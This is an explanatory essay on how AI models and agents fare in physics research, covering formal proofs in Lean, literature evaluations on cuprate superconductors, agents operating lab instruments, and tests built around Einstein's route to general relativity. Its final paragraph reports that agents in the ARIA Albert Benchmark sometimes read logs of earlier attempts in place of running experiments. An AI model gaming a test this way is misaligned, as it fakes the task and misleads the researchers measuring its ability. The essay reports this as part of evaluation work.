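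The proof also hasn't given physicists much new understanding so far. The written version is 1,147 pages long, and 虎嗅 reports that the committee relied on AI to digest the Lean code and admitted that it did not fully understand the proof. This is not evidence against the theorem, since the kernel can check a proof that nobody understands. But physicists often want to learn from a proof why something is true and where else the method might work, and for that somebody has to be able to read it.

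### Is Lean too rigid for new theories?

The history of Yang–Mills theory is also the best argument against asking for formal proofs early. Physicists used the theory for about seventy years before anyone proved that it exists, and they would not have the Standard Model if they had waited for the proof.

Physicists often change their definitions while building a theory, and in Lean a changed definition can break every theorem that depends on it. Krippendorf and colleagues concede that a step that takes one line on paper can take a day to formalize by hand, and that a formal theory may draw attention to loopholes and hide the physical meaning. For example, a physicist studying a pendulum replaces sin θ with θ and moves on. Lean rejects that as an equation, but accepts a proof that the two differ by at most θ³/6 when θ is positive, which is 0.00017 at 0.1 radians. The physicist then has to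 prove how much that error changes the period over a whole swing.

For Daniel Harlow, who studies quantum gravity at MIT, the difficulty comes even earlier. Most of his work is deciding what to do, and he may have finished 95% of the job by the time he can calculate anything. 虎嗅 quotes him as saying that nobody can hand over a Lean certificate that something is the theory of quantum gravity.

 Shalyt and others have proposed a semi-formal language as a compromise.

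Defenders of formalization reply that an author does not have to start from the foundations or prove everything. A theorem can include any assumption as a condition, and writing the conditions down shows where the gaps are. The conditions also remain part of the theorem, so if Claude's factorization formula had been a Lean theorem, Claude could not have applied it to a different physical system without proving that the conditions held there.

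On 25 November, a Stanford theorist who also works for OpenAI posted a 54-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, developed over several months with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists who examined it objected that the hardest steps, such as finding a physically reasonable quantum state, were either missing or assumed. Formalizing the proposal in Lean would require stating each of those assumptions in the theorem, where readers could find them without working through the whole argument. Lean still could not check whether the assumptions are true of gravity.

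The objection that formalization takes too much work is weaker now that AI models write many of the proofs. It still matters for new theories, because their definitions change more often than their other parts, and models write definitions badly.

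## Weighing experimental evidence: high-temperature superconductors

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't help a physicist choose between two measurements that seem to disagree. Researchers studying high-temperature superconductors have faced that choice for forty years.

Superconductors have to be cold to work. In ordinary ones, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, and the pairs carry current without resistance. In 1986 researchers discovered superconductivity in cuprates, which are ceramics containing copper and oxygen. Some cuprates work at temperatures up to about −140 °C, too high for the standard theory to explain. Physicists have proposed many other ways to bind the pairs but have not agreed on one. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) sorted the proposals into nine mechanisms and found that papers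 that took a position supported 1.8 of them on average.

Cuprate experiments are harder to judge than a disputed calculation, which anyone competent can recompute. Compounds differ, each instrument reveals only one aspect of a material, and some old results have turned out to be misleading while others remain decisive. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* that experimental physics has no equivalent of the proof checker or software test for quickly checking a proposed solution.

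### Sixty-seven questions for six systems

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya et al., 2025) tested how well language models handle the literature on high-temperature superconductors. Twelve experts on cuprates wrote 67 questions. Some ask for a number the field agrees on, and others ask for the evidence behind a disputed idea.

The team also built a library by collecting the papers cited in 15 review articles, adding 28 recent ones, and keeping the 1,726 that reported experiments. Two systems answered from this library alone: NotebookLM, a Google product that works from documents a user supplies, and a program the team wrote, which could also retrieve figures. The other four (GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5) searched the web. Experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave separate scores for balance,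 completeness, brevity, supporting evidence and the relevance of any images, with 0 for bad, 1 for acceptable and 2 for good.

NotebookLM scored highest for balance, completeness and evidence. Venugopalan and Kim (2026), two members of the team, credit the curated library in their account of the study, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*. The results only partly support this. The team's own program used the same library, but its answers were not measurably more complete than those of any web system. The study's significance tests imply that the team's program also scored below all the web systems except Claude on evidence. NotebookLM also had instructions to summarise the major points of view and to prefer experimental results, which probably helped it score well on balance.

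### Which way do the pairs point?

One of the questions is about the pairing symmetry of the cuprates. A wave describes each pair of electrons, and its value can depend on direction. In the simplest case, called s-wave, the value is the same in every direction. In a d-wave superconductor, it changes sign with every quarter turn and is zero along the diagonals. An uneven s-wave is also possible, in which the value shrinks along the diagonals but never changes sign.

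| Direction | Plain s-wave | Uneven s-wave (extreme case) | d-wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In photoemission experiments, light knocks electrons out of the crystal, and their energies show how tightly the pairs hold together in each direction. This gives the size of the value but not its sign, so it rules out the plain s-wave but can't distinguish between the last two columns. Measurements of how far a magnetic field penetrates the material have the same limitation. If the binding is zero in some directions, slight warming breaks pairs, and the depth increases linearly with temperature. This linear increase occurs in both of the last two columns, and impurities can obscure it.

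The tricrystal experiment does detect the sign. Researchers join three crystals at chosen angles and make a superconducting ring that crosses all three joins. The wave must match itself after a full circuit, so an ordinary ring traps magnetic flux in whole units. If the wave flips sign an odd number of times around the ring, the flux must compensate, and the ring traps half a unit. Experimenters have found half units in several cuprates. On this question, one tricrystal result should therefore count for more than many photoemission papers.

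NotebookLM reached the accepted conclusion, d-wave, and cited the tricrystal experiments first. But it used early penetration measurements to argue that s-wave pairing was still possible in cuprates with added electrons, even though its library included later papers that had overturned that claim. It also cited neutron scattering as evidence for a wave that is the same in all directions. The experts marked this as false, because in their view neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry, and none of the cited papers mentioned it. Two other references were not about cuprates.

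An instruction to present several points of view can make this kind of error more likely, because a refuted claim placed beside the accepted one looks like balance to readers who don't know it was refuted.

### Missing links and unread figures

The systems also missed evidence in papers that did not use the question's wording. One question was what evidence supports the idea that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a composition at which the material would change from one phase to another at absolute zero. The experts listed ten lines of evidence, including a peak in the heat capacity, kinks in ultrasound measurements and electrical resistance that stays proportional to temperature down to very low temperatures. The best answers covered only a few of the ten. Some of the papers they missed were in the library but never mentioned a quantum critical point.

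Figures caused the most trouble. To find the size of the vortices (small whirlpools of current that form in a magnetic field), an expert would compare a bright spot in a well-known microscope image with the scale bar and get about 100 ångströms, or 10 nanometres. Neither of the systems that could show images found that image. The team's program chose figures mainly by their captions and relied on the text's claims about the data.

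Guo and colleagues collected the models' answers in December 2024, and they acknowledge that the models were out of date by the time the paper appeared in a journal in March 2026. Some of the experts had noticed that newer models handled text better, but not figures. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, partly because very few people are qualified to grade the answers. The study is therefore a better guide to what the task requires than to what current models can do.

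Cheng and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, to score thousands of highly cited papers from 0 to 5 for their support of each of the nine mechanisms. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the overall pattern, which shows that the method is consistent but not that the majority is right. In one analysis, they also gave more weight to papers that were cited often or used new techniques. By their formula, a technique introduced thirty years ago counts for 22% as much as one introduced this year. This would penalise the tricrystal rings, which are about that old. A citation that refutes a paper would also raise its weight as much as one that supports it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot settle contradictions between theories.

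### An agent measures graphene

A physicist who doubts a published result can also repeat the measurement. In 2026 several groups let agents do this on real instruments. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) gave an agent control of a cryostat containing devices made of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In a stack of three sheets, the third can lie directly above the first (ABA) or be shifted again (ABC), and the agent had to find out which.

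The resistance of such a stack oscillates as the magnetic field changes. ABC should show one frequency and ABA two. The agent found only one, as expected for ABC, but its value matched the higher of the two expected for ABA. The number of cycles between two fields is the frequency times the difference in 1/field. For example, between 2 and 6 tesla, a frequency of 30 tesla completes 10 cycles, while a frequency of 3 tesla completes only one, too few to recognise. The agent noted that its scan also covered too few cycles to detect the lower frequency, and recorded that frequency as unresolved instead of absent.

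The agent then turned to other evidence, the mass of the charge carriers, which can be found from how fast the oscillations fade as the device warms. The mass fitted ABA and not ABC, so the agent concluded ABA. The operator, who did not know the right answer either, asked for a finer scan reaching lower fields, and the second frequency appeared. An expert had already measured the device and sealed his conclusion, which was ABA too. The agent also agreed with him on a four-layer device.

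People had chosen in advance the possible answers, the safe voltages and the software that converted raw readings into physical quantities. They had also written 29 recipes totaling about 45,000 words, including the rule about unresolved signals. The agent chose the measurements and their ranges, wrote the code, and decided when it had enough evidence. The expert who sealed the answers had also helped write the recipes and graded the agent's reasoning, so the agreement partly shows that the agent could apply his standards.

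When Gomez and colleagues removed the recipes and left only the software tools, Claude Opus 5 got the four-layer device wrong. Claude Fable 5 got it right, but its data did not support its arguments. Each result came from a single session, but in 300 further trials on paper, all six models designed better scans on average when they had the recipes.

The agent next looked for superconductivity in a different graphene device. The expert knew that the device superconducts in a narrow range of settings, and the recipe described roughly where. In its second session, the agent (running on Claude Opus 4.8) increased the electric field across the sheets to 0.60 volts per nanometre, found no loss of resistance, and concluded that the device does not superconduct. The superconducting region began just beyond that point. The agent found it after an operator pointed out that it had not used the full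 range of voltages. After the team added a rule about covering the whole range before reporting a negative result, the agent succeeded without help. Nobody would have had the same reason to question the first answer if the material had been unknown.

### Asking for the test that decides

Qiu, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AIMS*, describe an agent that revised its explanation as new evidence arrived. It studied two twisted layers of the semiconductor MoSe₂, in which electrons can freeze into regular patterns. The patterns that fill one third or two thirds of the available sites melted at about 17 kelvin. The half-filled pattern remained at 20 kelvin, the highest temperature measured.

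The researchers asked the agent why the half-filled pattern lasts longest, and suggested either ordinary thermal melting or melting influenced by the quantum motion of electrons hopping between sites. A calculation without hopping wrongly predicted that the half-filled pattern would melt first. An approximate calculation with hopping gave the right order but made the two-thirds pattern too stable. The agent also proposed explanations of its own, including uneven twisting of the layers.

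To decide between the explanations, the agent asked for a more exact calculation and a separate measurement of the sample's surface. In the new calculation, hopping raised the melting temperature of the half-filled pattern from about 5 to about 30 kelvin and lowered those of the other two patterns. The surface measurement showed a fold, but the temperature readings came from a uniform area away from it. The fold explained where the signals were strongest but not which pattern melted last, so the agent treated uneven twisting as a secondary factor. Its prompt had told it to propose a test for every remaining uncertainty, and people had supplied the explanation it settled on.

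Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform*, also left the question open. Their agent was given an optical bench with calibrated control routines and the theme of optical computing for AI, and it proposed using light to compare two inputs. A camera records the square of the total light field, so two overlapping fields a and b give a² + b² + 2ab when they are in step and a² + b² − 2ab when they are opposed. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves 4ab, which depends on both inputs together. The agent designed the measurement and confirmed that the signal could distinguish pairs of inputs. The interference is textbook physics, so the new part is the proposed use.

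### Seeing signals that are not there

Agents can also read too much into data. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026), an agent studied single defects in diamond, which respond to microwaves at a particular frequency. In one run, it added an unrequested measurement to check a weak signal. In another, it set the microwave frequency slightly wrong and did not identify the effect on its later results until a person advised it.

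Isogawa and colleagues replayed the records of the second run to see whether models would notice the error. The best success rate rose from 20% for GPT-5.4 to 55% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and more reasoning generally helped. On the simpler task of deciding whether a scan contained a resonance, more reasoning led to worse results. GPT-5.5 reported a resonance in 15% of the empty scans at its lowest reasoning setting and in 53% at its highest. A dip in a graph is hard to interpret without knowing how deep a real one would be. When the models first had to calculate how large a real signal should be, this false-positive rate stayed below 4% for every model and setting.

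### What an instrument adds to text

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus has access only to signals that people send. An agent with a cryostat can set a voltage and get a reading that contradicts its expectation, regardless of what a human rater would prefer. This gives the agent an empirical connection that text alone does not provide. But people had already worked out how to convert a reading into a density or a temperature, as Regnault and Thomson did for the thermometer.

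The connection also did not give the agent a way to judge which readings were enough. The graphene agent concluded that there was no superconductivity while it was measuring a real superconductor. Its later success depended on a rule about evidence that people wrote after seeing the mistake.

An AI agent could repeat a disputed cuprate measurement, but it would have to judge whether its own sample was good enough to settle the dispute. *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple version of that judgement. The agent measured a poor device, found no clear oscillations, tried two more scans, and then skipped the remaining steps and reported that it could accept none of the peaks. The criteria for accepting a peak came from instructions that the researchers had developed, and they say that each new type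 of device needs experts to help develop new ones.

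## Thought experiments and the 1911 test

In the graphene experiments, people gave the agent its question and the possible answers. In 1907 Albert Einstein found a question without being prompted by a new measurement. He was finishing a review article on special relativity, his theory of space and time for observers moving at constant speed, when he imagined somebody falling off a roof. Anything the falling person lets go of stays alongside, so there seems to be no gravity nearby. Einstein later called this the happiest thought of his life. It led him to general relativity, the modern theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915.

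Several researchers now use this episode to ask what AI still lacks. The lift version of the thought experiment shows what the reasoning involved.

### Light in a lift

Imagine a closed lift in empty space, with a rocket accelerating it upwards at 9.81 m/s², the acceleration of falling objects on Earth (g). When a passenger lets go of a ball, the floor accelerates up to meet it. To the passenger, the ball seems to fall just as it would in a lift standing on Earth. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small closed lift can show whether it is accelerating in space or standing on Earth. Physicists call this the equivalence principle.

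Now put a lamp on the ceiling, at a height h above the floor. Its light travels at speed c and takes a time h/c to reach the floor. During that time the floor gains a speed of g × h/c towards the light. Anyone moving towards a source of waves at a speed v, much lower than c, receives them more often by a fraction v/c. Dividing the floor's gain in speed by c, we find that the light arrives with its frequency raised by the fraction

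gh/c².

By the equivalence principle, the same must happen in a lift standing on Earth, where the floor isn't accelerating through space. Over 22.5 metres the fraction is 9.81 × 22.5 / (3 × 10⁸)², or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured this shift in 1960 by sending gamma rays up and down a tower at Harvard. Their result had an uncertainty of about 10% and agreed with the prediction.

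The shift means that the floor receives more waves per second than the ceiling sends. The lift on Earth is at rest, so every wave that leaves the ceiling reaches the floor, and waves cannot pile up in between. The floor can receive more waves per second only if a clock there runs slower than one at the ceiling. Clocks separated by 22.5 metres of height differ by one second after about 13 million years.

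The algebra is trivial. The harder steps are choosing the picture and assuming the equivalence principle. A rocket in empty space is an odd place to start thinking about gravity, and the principle doesn't follow from anything else in the argument. Einstein knew that it held for falling bodies and guessed that it held for light.

The argument also depends on knowing which effects to ignore. The floor moves while the light is on its way, but only by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, thousands of times less than the width of an atom. Gravity is weaker at the top of the tower, but only by seven parts in a million. Temperature cannot be ignored, because the atoms that emit and absorb the gamma rays vibrate faster when they are warmer. A difference of one degree between the two ends shifts the frequency by about as much as gravity does, so Pound and Rebka had to correct for it.

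In 1911 Einstein used the same reasoning to calculate how much the Sun bends passing starlight, and got half the value that general relativity later gave. The other half comes from the curvature of space, which nobody can detect inside one small lift.

### Inventing the premises

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) uses Einstein's discovery of general relativity to argue that language models lack abduction, the ability to invent an explanation for a surprising observation. He distinguishes abduction from deduction, which works out the consequences of a rule, and induction, which infers a rule from many examples. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but could not come up with the equivalence principle.

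His main evidence is that Einstein had almost no errors to learn from. Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program that improves by reducing its prediction errors would have gained little by replacing Newton's theory. Zahavy believes Einstein relied instead on the physical sensation of falling, and therefore proposes training AI in simulated worlds where it can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable instead of watching a video of a falling lift.

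The historical point is stronger than the one about sensation. A reader can follow every step of the lift argument without ever having felt their own weight, although inventing the argument may be different. Einstein also had more than prediction errors to guide him. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, which contradicts special relativity. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the literature could find contradictions of this kind.

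By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, to about one part in a billion. This is why all bodies fall alike. Physicists had known of the equality for two centuries, but Newton's theory assumed it without explanation, and Einstein decided that it needed one.

### From patterns to principles, and back

*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) centres on that kind of decision. It begins with the history of physics. Ancient astronomers predicted events from patterns. For example, 19 years contain almost exactly 235 lunar months, so a calendar maker could predict full moons without knowing what the Moon is. Kepler and others then found mathematical laws that fitted the data, and Newton, Maxwell and Einstein derived such laws from general principles.

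Shalyt and colleagues admit that this outline is rough. Ptolemy thought he was reasoning from principles about perfect circles, and Maxwell reached his equations using imaginary vortices that he later discarded. Shalyt and colleagues reply that they judge a result by whether it describes more phenomena with simpler mathematics, whatever its discoverer believed. By that standard the outline is reasonable.

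They then claim that prominent AI work has gone in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON produced explicit formulas. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for weather, predict very well without producing a law.

This claim is less secure because it depends on which systems count as prominent. The gluon formula and GPT-6's recovery of altered laws are both recent, and both are explicit formulas. GraphCast also doesn't fill a gap in physics, because scientists have had equations for the motion of air since the nineteenth century. Shalyt and colleagues themselves say the trend reflects what people have chosen to build, not a law of AI development.

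They add that some subjects may have no simple law to find. The lift argument works without knowledge of atoms because effects on very different scales can often be treated separately. For electrons in solids, they often can't be, and accurate prediction without an explanation may then be the best anyone can do.

Their last step is to sort discoveries into three overlapping categories.

| Kind of discovery | Examples by people | Examples by AI |
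|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | The transistor, Schwarzschild's solution for a black hole | Predicting protein shapes and the weather |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Higgs mechanism | Gluon formulas, a formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| New principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None |

The empty cell is the best-supported part of the argument. Chandra and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, also found no notable breakthrough by autonomous agents in theoretical physics. But few physicists have made a discovery of that kind, and capable agents have existed for only a year or two, so the empty cell is weak evidence of what AI will do next.

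### Which ideas are worth pursuing

Shalyt and colleagues do not think that AI lacks creativity. One of their examples is the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. According to China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the test on ten million solar systems, called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions. He added that it still drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

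A program can easily generate new ideas, but it is harder to judge which ones are worth pursuing, and Shalyt and colleagues think this is the skill AI lacks. The best physicists often have a "gut feeling" for it but rarely write it down as a procedure, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most experts would accept. Shalyt and colleagues contrast this with Bednorz and Müller, who worked against prevailing expectations for years before they discovered the cuprate superconductors.

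Chandra and colleagues have noticed similar weaknesses. In their experience, agents are poor at switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one that is still interesting, as a good researcher would. Einstein made such a switch in 1912, when he worked out a theory for gravitational fields that do not change with time before he attempted the general case. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The team has not measured any of this and says that other researchers may have had different experiences.

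Even if these impressions are right, the judgement of great physicists may not be a reliable skill. Einstein spent about thirty years after general relativity looking for a theory to unite gravity with electromagnetism, and failed. He had the same persistence and, presumably, the same taste as before. We hear much more about the unpopular ideas that worked than about those that didn't, so part of what looks like judgement may be luck.

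If so, AI could make up for weak judgement by trying far more ideas. Shalyt and colleagues recommend something like this for now, with systems that generate, test and refine many candidate principles. This is practical when a calculation can reject a bad idea, but much less so when the test is an experiment like Pound and Rebka's, which came half a century after the idea.

### A theorem prover in reverse

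Shalyt and colleagues propose a "reverse" theorem prover, in which the axioms are provisional rather than fixed as they are in Lean. An AI system would suggest some principles, use symbolic tools to work out their consequences, compare these with data and with one another, and revise the principles when it finds a conflict.

The lift shows how this might work. Suppose the system starts with these provisional axioms:

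- Uniform gravity and steady acceleration have the same effects, on light as well as on falling bodies.
- Light travels at speed c.
- Clocks that are at rest relative to each other run at the same rate.

The system would calculate from the first two axioms that the floor receives slightly more waves per second than the ceiling sends, but from the last axiom that the two rates are equal, because no waves can pile up. The axioms therefore contradict each other.

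Logic alone does not determine which axiom to give up. The system could keep Newton's universal time and restrict the equivalence principle to falling bodies, the only case anyone had tested by 1907. Einstein gave up universal time instead. Shalyt and colleagues hope that contradictions could guide the search as prediction errors guide a neural network's training. But a contradiction only shows that something is wrong, and it has no size that the system could reduce a little at a time, as a network does with its prediction error.

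An unwritten assumption would cause more trouble. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations of general relativity, but rejected them because they did not seem to reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Zahavy explains that they had made a wrong assumption about unchanging gravitational fields, which delayed Einstein by two years. A search that dropped one listed principle at a time would have found this mistake only if the assumption was on the list.

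Ido Kaminer, one of Shalyt's co-authors, is preparing a narrower version. It starts from a known theory that works at low energies and searches for deeper theories that would reduce to it. This is easier to automate because the search has a definite target.

Shalyt and colleagues also suggest a "semi-formal" language for theories that are still being developed. They think Lean is too rigid at that stage and ordinary language too ambiguous. The new language would be exact enough for a program to derive consequences and find inconsistencies, but would allow approximate principles and incomplete analogies.

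A semi-formal language would have to handle conditions such as the words "small closed lift" in the equivalence principle. In Lean, somebody would have to say exactly how small the lift must be or prove how large the error could get, while a reader of the English version can forget the condition. A semi-formal version might attach the condition to the principle without a proof, so that a program could warn anyone who applied the principle to starlight crossing the whole region around the Sun. Shalyt and colleagues describe what the language should do but have not built one, and any flexibility they add will weaken the guarantee that makes Lean useful.

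### Training a model on old texts

Zahavy and Shalyt make claims about what models cannot do, and the obvious test is whether a model can repeat Einstein's discovery. Modern language models are trained on many accounts of general relativity, so the test needs a model trained without them. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity on its own. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports him as saying that if it could, "that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

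By 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle and worked out the frequency shift in the lift. The thought experiment could therefore be in the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff, at least if the data included German physics journals. The model would still have to work out that gravity is a matter of curved space and then find the right equations, but Zahavy thinks the search for the equations is the part that current AI could plausibly do. A test of whether a model can invent the equivalence principle would need training texts from before 1907.

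In March 2026 the independent researcher Michael Hla published "Machina Mirabilis", a language model trained on texts from before 1900. He wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity.

Hla first trained the model on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old text, then on physics texts. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a further stage, in which one version practised explaining why nineteenth-century physics failed to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect and the radiation from hot objects. Hla then gave the model descriptions of such observations and of Einstein's lift thought experiment.

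According to *Science and Technology Daily*, which summarises a feature in *Nature*, the model mostly failed. It wrote plausible physics in the style of its period without relating the phenomena to one another. Its best answer was that light in the photoelectric effect breaks up into a large number of independent pulses.

That is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905, but it leaves out the most useful part, that each pulse carries an energy proportional to the light's frequency. This leads to the formula that confused Redish and Kuo's students, and an experimenter can test it by changing the colour of the light. The idea of independent pulses alone does not predict what will happen when the colour changes.

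Even this partial success is hard to interpret. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard version's training text "includes some post-1900 data", so Hla built a cleaner version. A bigger problem is that Hla knew which observations would turn out to matter. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and did not know which would overturn their theories. The lift prompt also gave the model the picture, which is one of the hardest things to come up with.

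The failures are no easier to interpret. The cleaner model is tiny by current standards, with 3.3 billion parameters and a limit of about 1,500 words at a time. It may have failed because language models cannot make Einstein's leap, or because this one was too small to follow the physics.

A larger model does not remove the problem of leaks, because the extra text needed to make it capable is more likely to include material from after the cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, about twelve times as much text as Hla used. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the talkie team lists the 1911 question among its research aims. But Nick Levine, a member of the team, and his colleagues found that their model could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s, because archives contain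 wrongly dated documents and digitised books have errors.

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) want to extend the approach to other known breakthroughs. Their system could ask for experiments, and people would respond only if the experiment was possible at the time. This would test judgement better than Hla's version, because the system would have to work out for itself which observations to ask about.

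### Open problems and missing data

Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to the same type of GPT-based agents that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. The paper mentions this only briefly in its conclusion, without naming the problems there, so readers cannot tell from it whether the physics problems were simply harder.

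Another possible reason is that a mathematical conjecture is already a precise statement, while physicists often still have to decide what to calculate. AI has done well on questions from physics that mathematicians had already made precise. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, which settled another of the Millennium Prize problems. The equations treat a fluid as continuous and stop applying at the scale of molecules, so the proof does not mean that water can move infinitely fast.

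Physicists have also succeeded by choosing a question themselves and using agents to help answer it. Chandra and colleagues cite, among others, a 2026 proof by Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi about jamming, the point at which loose grains lock into a rigid mass. Parisi had already won a Nobel Prize for his theory of disordered systems, so he was well able to choose an interesting question himself.

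The lack of breakthroughs may instead be due to physics itself. Kagan-Kans points out that experiment ties physics to the real world, and that its biggest questions are so open that nobody knows how quickly AI can help. Quantum gravity is the clearest example. Physicists expect its effects to become strong in collisions nearly a million billion times more energetic than those at the Large Hadron Collider. Even a theorist with perfect judgement, human or machine, might have no way to find out which theory is right.

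Einstein's case partly answers this. He found general relativity without any new data, by taking an old and very precise measurement seriously. Physicists might likewise already know the fact they need now and take it for granted. But Einstein could check his theory almost at once. In November 1915 he correctly calculated the unexplained part of Mercury's motion, and in 1919 astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse. A theory of quantum gravity may not have such easy tests.

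To separate the two explanations, Shalyt and colleagues suggest putting AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws and having them rediscover known theories from old data. If the systems succeed at both but still find nothing new about the real world, the obstacle is probably in physics. No system has reached that point, since the best model in *DiscoverPhysics* passed only about half of the simulated worlds.

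The British government research funding agency ARIA (2026) runs a similar test, the Albert Benchmark, in which agents have to work out the rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, agents that could see the logs of previous attempts sometimes tried to read those instead of doing new experiments. Researchers can close that loophole, but the test would still differ from real physics because somebody wrote the laws of each simulated world, so the agents can count on there being a law to find.
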